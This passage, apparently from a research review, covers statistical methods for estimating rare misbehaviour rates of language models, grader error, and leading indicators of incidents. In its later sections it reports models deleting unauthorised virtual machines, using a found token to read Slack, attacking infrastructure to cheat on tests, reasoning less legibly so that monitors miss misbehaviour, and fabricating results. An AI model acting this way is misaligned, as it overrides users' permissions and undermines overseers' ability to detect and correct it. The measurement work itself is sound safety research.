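where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the safety-trained model and $\alpha = 0$ the base model, while positive values undo the training and then overshoot. In the cases they measured, the logarithm of the failure rate rose almost in a straight line with $\alpha$ until failures became so common that it levelled off.

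Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is the open model Qwen3-8B, trained to write code that compares two secret codes in the same amount of time whether or not they match. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. A line fitted through four settings between $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 4.5$, and extended down to both versions, came within a factor of about 2.5 of the counted rates. Fitting the line took 4,096 replies, about 87 times fewer than counting did. The researchers attribute part of this success to luck.

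ALE replaces the four measurements with one. Besides the failure rate at a single setting $\alpha^\ast$, it needs the slope of the line, and it gets this from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is

$$s = \frac{d \ln P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d \ln P_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} \;\Big|\; y \text{ fails}\right].$$

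The slope $s$ is the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing reply changes with $\alpha$. Each reply's rate can be computed from token probabilities already calculated. The forecast at another setting $\beta$ is $\hat P(\alpha^\ast)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^\ast)s}$.

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at $\alpha^\ast = 4.5$, a rate of 12.1%. With an illustrative slope of 1.8, the base model would fail in about 3.7 of every 100,000 replies and the safety-trained model in about 0.6. The forecast depends exponentially on the slope, so a slope 10% too low would raise the safety-trained model's forecast rate 2.7-fold.

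Choosing $\alpha^\ast$ matters because the line bends as failures approach 100%. ALE finds the bend by measuring how far the distribution of replies has moved from the base model's, which doesn't require grading any replies. If the blending changed only how often the model failed, this distance would level off at $-\ln P(0)$ once every reply failed, or 11.5 for a base rate of one in 100,000. In practice the replies change in other ways too, so ALE uses the distance only to locate the straight part of the line.

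Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, some of which were below 10 per 100,000. On short expressions like the one in the main example, ALE needed about 14,000 graded replies, compared with 56,000 for an importance-sampling method adapted from Angell and colleagues. ALE also generated about 36,000 ungraded replies, so it saved little computing. It helps most when grading is expensive, for instance when people do it. The importance-sampling method was slightly more accurate on these short tasks, with a median error of 1.19× against 1.36× for ALE.

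The comparison is quite different for longer pieces of code, which can fail in more than one way. The next table shows five of the twelve cases, with each estimate given as a multiple of the counted rate. "Overlap" is the share of the real failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures from the less safe blend.

| Counted failures per 100,000 | ALE | Reweighting ALE's replies | Rival importance sampling | Overlap |
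|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 390 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 19 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 97% |

Importance sampling is unreliable when the less safe model rarely makes some of the mistakes that the original model makes. Suppose a model makes one mistake twice in a million replies and another 20 times in a million, and the less safe version makes only the first one often. A sample of practical size will probably contain no example of the second mistake, so the estimate will be around 2 per million instead of 22. The formula is still right on average, because a sample will occasionally include the second mistake and give it a huge weight. This probably happened in the case where the estimate was 11 times too high. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal this error, since they reflect only the failures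 in the sample.

ALE's estimates can be wrong when the line isn't straight. Starting too close to the bend makes the slope too shallow and the estimate too high. If the most common mistake changes along the path, the line can curve the other way and make the estimate too low. An auditor can't see the overlap or the curve without counting the rare failures directly, which these methods are supposed to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates from the same replies, and a large gap between them is at least a reason for suspicion. Their evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code.

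### Spending more replies on suspicious beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the wrong-mistake problem by drawing every word from the original model. Their method comes from molecular simulation. The model starts many replies at once, and at intervals a program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end badly. The program copies replies in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. It divides a copied reply's weight among the copies and gives the weight of dropped replies to others in the same group, so each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure, and it is right on average however the program forms the groups.

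Poorly chosen groups can still make the estimate very imprecise. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic ending to a children's story about 1.2 times per 100,000 attempts. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity classifier later, and it matched the precision of ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. Random grouping was about five times less efficient than ordinary sampling, and 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero. With the best grouping, the average of 40 runs came within 4% of the true rate, but single-run estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

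Judging by the published spreads, Angell and colleagues' importance sampling was less precise than ordinary sampling on this prompt. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves on a tiny model, so it doesn't refute the earlier savings of 10 to 20 times, but it suggests that such savings depend heavily on the task.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of misbehaviour after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story and reused the old samples, most versions of their method still gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The importance-sampling methods had concentrated on the original, narrower definition, and their estimates were about 60% too low.

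### From single prompts to a rate of use

These methods estimate the risk of particular prompts, but a forecast needs the rate over all use. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are a representative sample of prompts, such as the prefixes in a deployment simulation, the expected rate is the average of their elicitation probabilities:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p(x_i).$$

The gain over an ordinary replay depends on where the failures come from. If a replay takes one graded reply per prompt, the variance of its estimated rate is

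$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[p(x)]}_{\text{which prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}_{\text{luck in the replies}}\Big).$$

Measuring each $p(x)$ exactly removes only the second term. If all prompts have the same small risk, a few prompts are then enough because the first term is zero. More precise measurement does not help if a few rare prompts always fail, because the second term is already zero.

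An invented example has some of both.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Elicitation probability | Failures per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| Sensitive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Peculiar | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 | 2 |

A sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing a peculiar one. If it doesn't, the estimate is 2 failures per 100 million conversations instead of 4, however carefully the analyst measures each prompt, and if it does, the estimate jumps to 22. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues address this by using the sampled elicitation probabilities for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for anything too rare to appear in the sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often a small story-writing model produces unusually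 hard-to-read text, also suggests combining precise estimates for a few prompts with that kind of extrapolation.

A developer who wants only the overall rate doesn't need hundreds of replies to each prompt, because a single importance-weighted reply per prompt gives the right answer on average. Angell and colleagues list everyday prompts, multi-turn conversations, and models that reason before they answer as future applications. Their experiments didn't cover the last two, and long chains of reasoning would make the weights harder to control. Outside auditors could use importance sampling and ALE only on open models, since both need access that companies rarely give to outsiders.

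All of these methods also depend on failures leaving some trace in the available prompts or replies. If a model deliberately misbehaved very rarely, the sample could contain no examples of that misbehavior.

For ordinary failures, a developer could test the combination without waiting for a release. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study drew on 700,000 real conversations with that model. OpenAI could fit the line to 1,000 prefixes from those conversations and forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among the rest. This would replace the model-written requests in Jones and colleagues' experiments with requests from real users.

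## Errors made by the automated graders that count incidents

A sample of 700,000 conversations is too large for people to read, so most studies of sampled use rely on an automated grader to decide which replies count as misbehaviour. Graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. When failures are rare, the mistaken flags can easily outnumber the correct ones, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the share of flags that are mistaken.

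A grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. Many papers report specificity, $1-f$, instead. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on both the grader and how common failures are.

### Why a good grader can give a bad rate

If the true misbehaviour rate is $r$, the grader will on average report

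$$\tilde r = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Most people would call that an excellent grader. In a million replies it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

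The reported rate is 109 per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate of 10, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 118. In a sample of 100,000 replies, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

Tests of graders often contain so many failures that they hide how many alerts would be false in deployment. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that an attacker has redirected, for example through instructions planted in an email. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained would score a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. But with 2% of sessions hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about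 one in 13. With the same error rates and 10 hijacked sessions per 100,000, about one alert in 2,500 would be correct.

OpenAI's graders must have far fewer false positives than the one in the worked example, at least in some categories. The reported rate includes every mistaken flag, so GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 per 100,000 for extremism means the grader wrongly flagged no more than about 5 in 100,000 acceptable replies. The rate does not show how many of the flags were correct.

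### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the true rate follows from the reported one. Collecting the terms in $r$ gives $\tilde r = f + (s-f)\,r$, and therefore

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language models that grade other models. In the worked example, subtracting 100 from 109 and dividing the remaining 9 by 0.899 gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

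The correction depends on knowing the false-positive rate almost exactly. The next table applies it to the same reported rate with slightly different assumptions about the grader.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08% | 32 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.11% | −1 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 11 |

Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate, while an error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes it. At this true incident rate, an error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate about 10,000 times as much as an equally large error in the sensitivity.

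Measuring $f$ precisely enough takes a very large number of human labels. If people labelled 100,000 randomly chosen replies, the standard error of the estimated false-positive rate would be 0.01 percentage points, the same size as the error that doubled the estimate. This alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 11 per 100,000. But the labelled replies would contain about ten real failures, and counting those directly would give a standard error of only 3 per 100,000. For rare failures, correcting the grader's count can therefore give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

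Published studies have far fewer labels than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier got 3 of 94 human-labelled pairs wrong, which gave an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. The correction treats any reported rate below 3.2% as zero, but with only three errors, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for a set of film recommendations from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

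It is usually cheaper to have people check the flags themselves. The true rate is also equal to

$$r = \frac{\tilde r \times \text{precision}}{s},$$

which doesn't contain $f$. If people checked 500 of the 1,090 flags in the worked example, they could estimate the precision with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is 15% of its value. That would put the rate at roughly 10 per 100,000, give or take 1.5, provided the sensitivity is known. Estimating the sensitivity is the remaining difficulty, because the ten missed failures are hidden among almost a million unflagged replies.

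### Combining human and grader labels

Another way to use a few human labels is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. People label a random sample of replies, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger one. The human labels provide the estimate, and the grader's labels adjust it for any difference between the two samples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version, PPI++, in a form equivalent to

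$$\hat r = \bar y + \lambda\,(g_{\text{large}} - g_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate that people found in the small sample, and the two $g$ terms are the shares of each sample that the grader flagged. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the original method, while PPI++ sets it to minimise the variance. Suppose people find failures in 6% of 1,000 replies, and the grader flags 8% of those replies and 7% of another 100,000. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 5%.

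The grader's mistakes affect both $g$ terms equally on average and cancel, so the estimate doesn't require knowing $s$ or $f$. When the grader is poor, PPI++ lowers $\lambda$ and the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. PPI++ is therefore much more robust than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it gains little information from a grader whose flags are mostly wrong.

With $n$ human labels and $N$ further replies labelled only by the grader, the variance of PPI++ in large samples is

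$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and grader labels. For rare failures, $\rho^2$ is close to sensitivity times precision. In the worked example that is about 0.07, so even an unlimited number of grader labels would reduce the variance by only 7%. If the precision were 90% instead of 8%, the possible reduction would be about 81%, equivalent to having five times as many human labels. A team with rare failures therefore has more to gain from reducing false positives than from grading more replies.

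In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the estimate by limiting how bad the grader could be. They use replies labelled by both people and the grader to calculate a range for the grader's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate, normally 75% credible intervals. They then find the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable, keeping the last two within their ranges. This constraint introduces a small bias when a range is wrong, but it reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate.

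The researchers tested the method on two public datasets. In one, a language model classified online comments as toxic or not, and in the other, a chatbot sometimes gave unsafe replies. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A second version grouped replies by the grader's confidence and estimated error rates for each group, which reduced mean squared error by up to about 23% on the first dataset and by over 30% on the second. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

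In the main simulations, 40–60% of replies were failures, so the results provide little evidence about rare misbehaviour. In a harder test, the true failure rate was 1%, and the grader had a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With 25 to 100 human labels and 10,000 from the grader alone, the method's average estimate was about 2%, almost the same as the grader's uncorrected rate. At 100 human labels, the typical error was still nearly 8 percentage points, presumably because a few runs had very large errors. The method did help with a much worse grader, whose uncorrected rate would have been about 30%, but the average estimate was again about twice the true rate.

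At 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 100 replies will usually contain no failures and no flags. An equal-tailed 75% interval for the false-positive rate then runs from about 0.13% to 2.0%, which excludes the true 0.1% of the worked example. The grader's reported rate of 0.109% is also below this range, so the method would attribute every flag to error and estimate a failure rate of zero.

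### Accuracy that varies between conversations

A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences between kinds of conversation. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies in violent fiction but only 0.05% elsewhere. If fiction makes up 1% of use, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%. If its share rises to 2%, the reported rate of misbehaviour climbs from about 109 to 158 per 100,000, although the model behaves as before. After a Rogan–Gladen correction using the old false-positive rate, the estimate would rise from 10 to 65 per 100,000.

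Automated graders also miss some kinds of incidents more often than others. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with human review of test conversations for a food-ordering agent already in use. In the paper's qualitative ratings, the judge was moderately good at spotting problems visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language or an invented statistic. It rarely caught problems that could be detected only by remembering earlier turns, such as an order placed without the customer's confirmation. In one batch, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the system's quality gate reported none of them.

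That zero mostly reflects how the company had built the system. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, including 114 about confirmations or shopping cart contents. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues note that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover a rate from a gate that never reports a quality problem. Connecting the judge's notes to the gate might fix this, but more human labels wouldn't.

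A detector can also fail on conversations unlike those it was trained on. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did no better than chance on another. A general-purpose language model with a monitoring prompt transferred to the second collection, but at a 2% attack rate, more than 90% of its alerts would have been false alarms.

### Accuracy that varies between models

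Forecasts often compare a new model with an old one, and developers may assume that the grader is equally accurate for both. Fiedler tested this assumption using biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged whether two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered each question correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
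|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. The correction divides by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which was only 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it magnified small errors. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

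Fiedler recommends checking whether this denominator differs between the models before sharing error rates between them, but passing the check does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the check found no clear difference and the models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Graders of misbehaviour are usually more accurate than this, and with a denominator near 0.9, dividing magnifies errors only slightly. But the failures they count are also much rarer, so a tiny difference in the false-positive rate can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose two models both misbehave 10 times per 100,000 replies, but the grader's false-positive rate is 0.10% for the old model and 0.12% for the new one, perhaps because of its writing style. If the correction uses the old model's error rates, the estimate for the new model would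 be 32 per 100,000, an apparent tripling.

### When forecast and outcome share a grader

Because deployment simulation uses the same frozen graders before and after release, a forecast and its validation can agree while both are wrong.

If a grader catches one failure in five and produces no false positives, a true rate of 50 per 100,000 will be measured as 10 per 100,000 in both the replay and real use. The multiplicative error will be 1×, the best possible score, although both measured rates are five times too low. False positives can also make a poor forecast look good. If failures occur at 5 per 100,000 in replay and 20 per 100,000 in real use, the forecast is too low by a factor of four. The grader from the worked example would report rates of about 104 and 118, an apparent error of only 1.13×.

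A second grader can reveal some of these errors, especially if it comes from another company. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade other models in the GPT-5 series, and it might share some of their blind spots. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. Two graders can agree because they make the same mistake, so the better check is to have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged replies from both the replay and real use.

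People who check the grader's decisions should label the replies without seeing those decisions. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the automated judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls people's labels towards the verdict. Comparing overall rates isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. In the same study, the judge made 24 mistakes, but its overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low because 8 false positives partly offset 16 false negatives. With a different mix of replies, the errors might offset each other less.

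### Misbehaviour visible only in the model's reasoning

Graders cannot detect some misbehaviour from the reply alone. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts, for example, depends on doubts that the model expressed in its written reasoning. If a later model made the same false statement without writing down its doubt, the grader would have no evidence of fabrication, and the measured rate would fall even though the user was no better off.

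Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to obscure their intent. In their WildChat test, hiding the reasoning from the grader did not make forecasts significantly worse, but the real rates used for comparison still came from a grader that could see it. If the reasoning became uninformative, the forecast and the measured rate could miss the same failures and still agree.

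OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. But the drop in incriminating information also appeared in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations.

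This complicates comparisons between Astra and earlier models. If false positives are negligible, the change in the reported rate is

$$\frac{\tilde r_{\text{new}}}{\tilde r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}.$$

A reported incident rate can halve because misbehaviour halved or because the graders caught half as large a share of it. In OpenAI's coding replay, Astra had 53% fewer flagged severe actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the graders caught 80% of Sol's severe actions, they would have had to catch only about 37% of Astra's for the true numbers to be equal. A drop that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which also leave evidence in the tool calls, but it is more plausible for misbehaviour defined by what the model knew or intended.

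On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limitations of monitoring. The overview also calls for ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the model's reasoning. For some categories, graders can use direct evidence, such as by comparing a coding agent's claim that its tests passed with the recorded test results. This would keep the measured rate of false claims comparable across models even if later ones wrote less about what they were doing.

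## Leading indicators of incidents

Severe incidents are too rare to be useful for predicting later ones, so safety teams look for something more common that changes first. A leading indicator is a quantity measured before incidents occur that has been claimed or shown to predict their rate. Examples include near misses reported by pilots and the elicitation probabilities of prompts that have not yet produced a failure.

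### What an indicator has to show

An indicator must be available early enough for someone to act on it. It must also predict the later rate better than the previous rate does. Complaints about a chatbot might follow its misbehaviour rate closely and still fail this test, because last month's misbehaviour rate may already contain everything the complaints reveal. With $r_t$ as the rate in period $t$ and $I_t$ as the indicator, one way to check is to fit

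$$\ln r_{t+1} = a + b \ln r_t + c \ln I_t$$

and see whether the last term improves forecasts for periods that the analyst did not use in the fit.

An indicator must also keep predicting incidents after people start using it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Instead of making the model safer, a developer who wants fewer safety flags can loosen the grader or teach the model to describe its actions more innocently, which would reduce the flags without lowering the later rate of harm.

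Testing a leading indicator requires a fair number of later incidents. A rise from three severe incidents to six could easily happen by chance, so it would not confirm an indicator that had correctly predicted a doubling. Researchers therefore tend to test indicators against moderately serious events and assume the result holds for the worst ones.

| Proposed indicator | How far anyone has tested it |
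|---|---|
| Minor events of the same kind | In workplaces, with mixed results |
| Near misses | Against crashes on roads; only proposed for AI |
| Flags on internal use before release | One rough check against monitored use inside OpenAI |
| Growth in exposure | Would have overshot in one set of chatbot estimates |
| User reports | News-based reports matched California's collision records poorly; untested as a forecast for chatbots |

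### Minor events and the accident triangle

The best-known argument for counting minor events comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that the ratio was fixed, and therefore that cutting the accidents at the bottom would cut the deaths at the top by the same proportion.

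Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, reviewed Heinrich's work and could not find the records behind its ratio of minor to major injuries. He also cited American workers' compensation data showing that small claims had fallen several times as fast as the most expensive ones. A falling injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of major accidents, because slips and falls have little to do with the causes of explosions. The standard example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. A review panel later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it had the risk of major accidents under control.

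Minor events can help to identify dangerous sites, even though the number of minor injuries per death varies. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found in 2018 that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death, probably because badly run mines have more of both.

The ratio of minor to severe events changes whenever the mix of causes changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month a coding agent overstates its success in 9,000 minor cases and 5 severe ones, and misuses passwords in 100 minor cases and 50 severe ones. If the developer halves the overstatements, minor events fall by 49% but severe ones by only 5%. A manager who relied on the triangle would expect severe events to fall by almost half. Counting each kind of failure separately avoids this error, provided that the minor and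 severe events within each kind share a cause.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, perhaps because someone intervened in time. It can resemble a severe incident more closely than a minor injury does, since every step but the last may have gone wrong.

Other industries routinely collect near misses. International aviation rules provide for investigating them without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The Decoder describes a report that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and trying to hide what they had done. Calculating an incident rate from such a count would also require a measure of total usage.

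Counts of near misses also depend on trust, since pilots may report more if their airline promises not to punish them. The reports are still useful for finding causes, because that requires only that each report be accurate.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. One rule covers near misses that reveal a failure other systems might share. Another groups small incidents with the same root cause so that officials assess their severity together. The researchers applied the rules to ten documented incidents and variations on them. Five incidents would have led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no response. The near-miss rule raised an alert about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, because the exposure had done little harm but could have done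 much more. The rules screened out an alleged ricin plot, although the researchers had labelled it a near miss.

This exercise shows which cases the rules would catch, but it doesn't test prediction. All ten cases had already attracted attention, and the study includes no sample of ordinary events from which to calculate the rules' false alarm rate.

For harms that occur continuously, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks do something similar with fraud losses. Such a trigger can be slow even with a steady flow of reports. Suppose a company averages 20 reports a week and investigates when it gets 34 or more, which would happen by chance about once in seven years. If the average rose to 30, each week would have about a one-in-four chance of reaching 34, so the company would take about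 a month on average to start investigating. A lower threshold would be faster but would cause more false alarms.

### Disengagements, hard braking and crashes

Measuring the fatality rate of self-driving cars takes hundreds of millions of miles, so developers needed a leading indicator. California provided one by requiring companies to report disengagements, which occur when the technology fails or a safety driver has to take over immediately. A disengagement seems like an ideal near miss, since the car might have crashed without intervention.

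Disengagement rates depend heavily on where a company tests and when its drivers think they need to take over, so a company can improve its rate by testing on easier roads. In California's reports for 2022, Cruise drove roughly 96,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo roughly 17,000, which made Cruise look more than five times as reliable. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. One crash can't establish which company's cars were safer, but the reports couldn't have measured the risk of the driverless service because they covered only testing with a safety driver.

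The evidence for near-crashes is stronger, though it comes mostly from human drivers. An American study that recorded about 100 cars for a year identified 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues compared the two in 2010 and found them closely enough related for near-crashes to be useful when crashes were scarce. Estimates of how much a risk factor, such as distraction, increased the danger tended to be too low when based on near-crashes. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study offers little evidence about deaths.

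Google researchers reported in 2026 that about 18 times as many road segments in California and Virginia had hard-braking events as had reported crashes. Segments with more hard braking also tended to have more crashes, after accounting for factors such as traffic volume. Engineers can therefore use hard-braking data to help find dangerous junctions. The results are less useful for comparing the safety of self-driving systems, because the study compared places and the drivers were people. A developer could also reduce hard braking by making its cars slower to brake, which would make them more dangerous.

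Crash records for self-driving cars allow a more direct check of the fixed-ratio assumption. In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The last row of the table comes from dividing the published rates.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes per million miles | 2.1 | 4.68 |
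| Crashes with a reported injury per million miles | 0.6 | 2.80 |
| Injury crashes per 100 police-reported crashes | 29 | 60 |

Applying the human ratio to Waymo's police-reported crashes would predict about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the observed rate. A cautious car that other drivers often bump at low speed would produce this pattern. But the observed rate comes from only about four injury crashes. With nine predicted, four or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The two categories also come from partly different reporting systems. These data give reason to suspect that the ratio differs between human and automated drivers, but they don't prove it.

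### Flags on coding work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks are a different kind of leading indicator because they measure a new model before its wider release. A monitor rates the severity of the model's behaviour in each task from 0 to 4. Low ratings are mostly for problems like overstated confidence. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

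In the GPT-5.6 card of 9 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in these replays. Sol was more persistent, sometimes beyond what the user intended. In one case during real internal use, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and it later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI stressed that absolute rates remained low.

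OpenAI also monitored its employees' actual use of Sol and saw increases "of similar magnitude". This is the closest the coding replays have come to a test against a new model's realised rate, and the replay did better than a forecast of no change. The test is weak, though. Some of the replayed conversations came from a pre-final version of Sol, so employees were already using a version of the model when OpenAI collected them, and the replay may have confirmed a change that was already visible. The result also covers only one pair of models within one company, and OpenAI describes the match only in words.

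OpenAI gave exact figures for GPT-6 Astra. Severe flags fell 53% relative to Sol on the same 54,218 tasks, and minor flags fell less. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rows.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | −53% |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −30% |
| Lower-severity flags per severe flag | 145 | 217 | |

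Neither model received a severity 4 flag. If the two sets of flags are independent, a 95% interval for the fall in severe flags runs from about 30% to 69%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although Astra's less revealing reasoning may account for part of it.

These figures also test the accident triangle. If Sol's ratio of severe to lower-severity flags had held, the 30% fall in lower-severity flags would have meant about 51 severe flags for Astra, but there were 34. The difference between the two models' ratios is borderline significant ($p \approx 0.05$). Forecasting from minor events would have understated the improvement here, but it could overstate it in other cases.

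One category rose even though the total fell. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access tokens. One of OpenAI's four published examples of severe behaviour began with such a search. A user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A security team would want to track this category separately from the total.

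OpenAI said in July that measuring and reducing Sol's overreach was a major focus of its research, so it is already using this kind of indicator as a target. Astra's lower count could reflect a general improvement or one limited to familiar situations. After the July intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking other infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

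This zero did not hold in the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tasks, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the intended scope and attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade using it. Nobody has published a comparison between the Astra replay and the rate of severe actions after release.

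### Growth in exposure and reports from users

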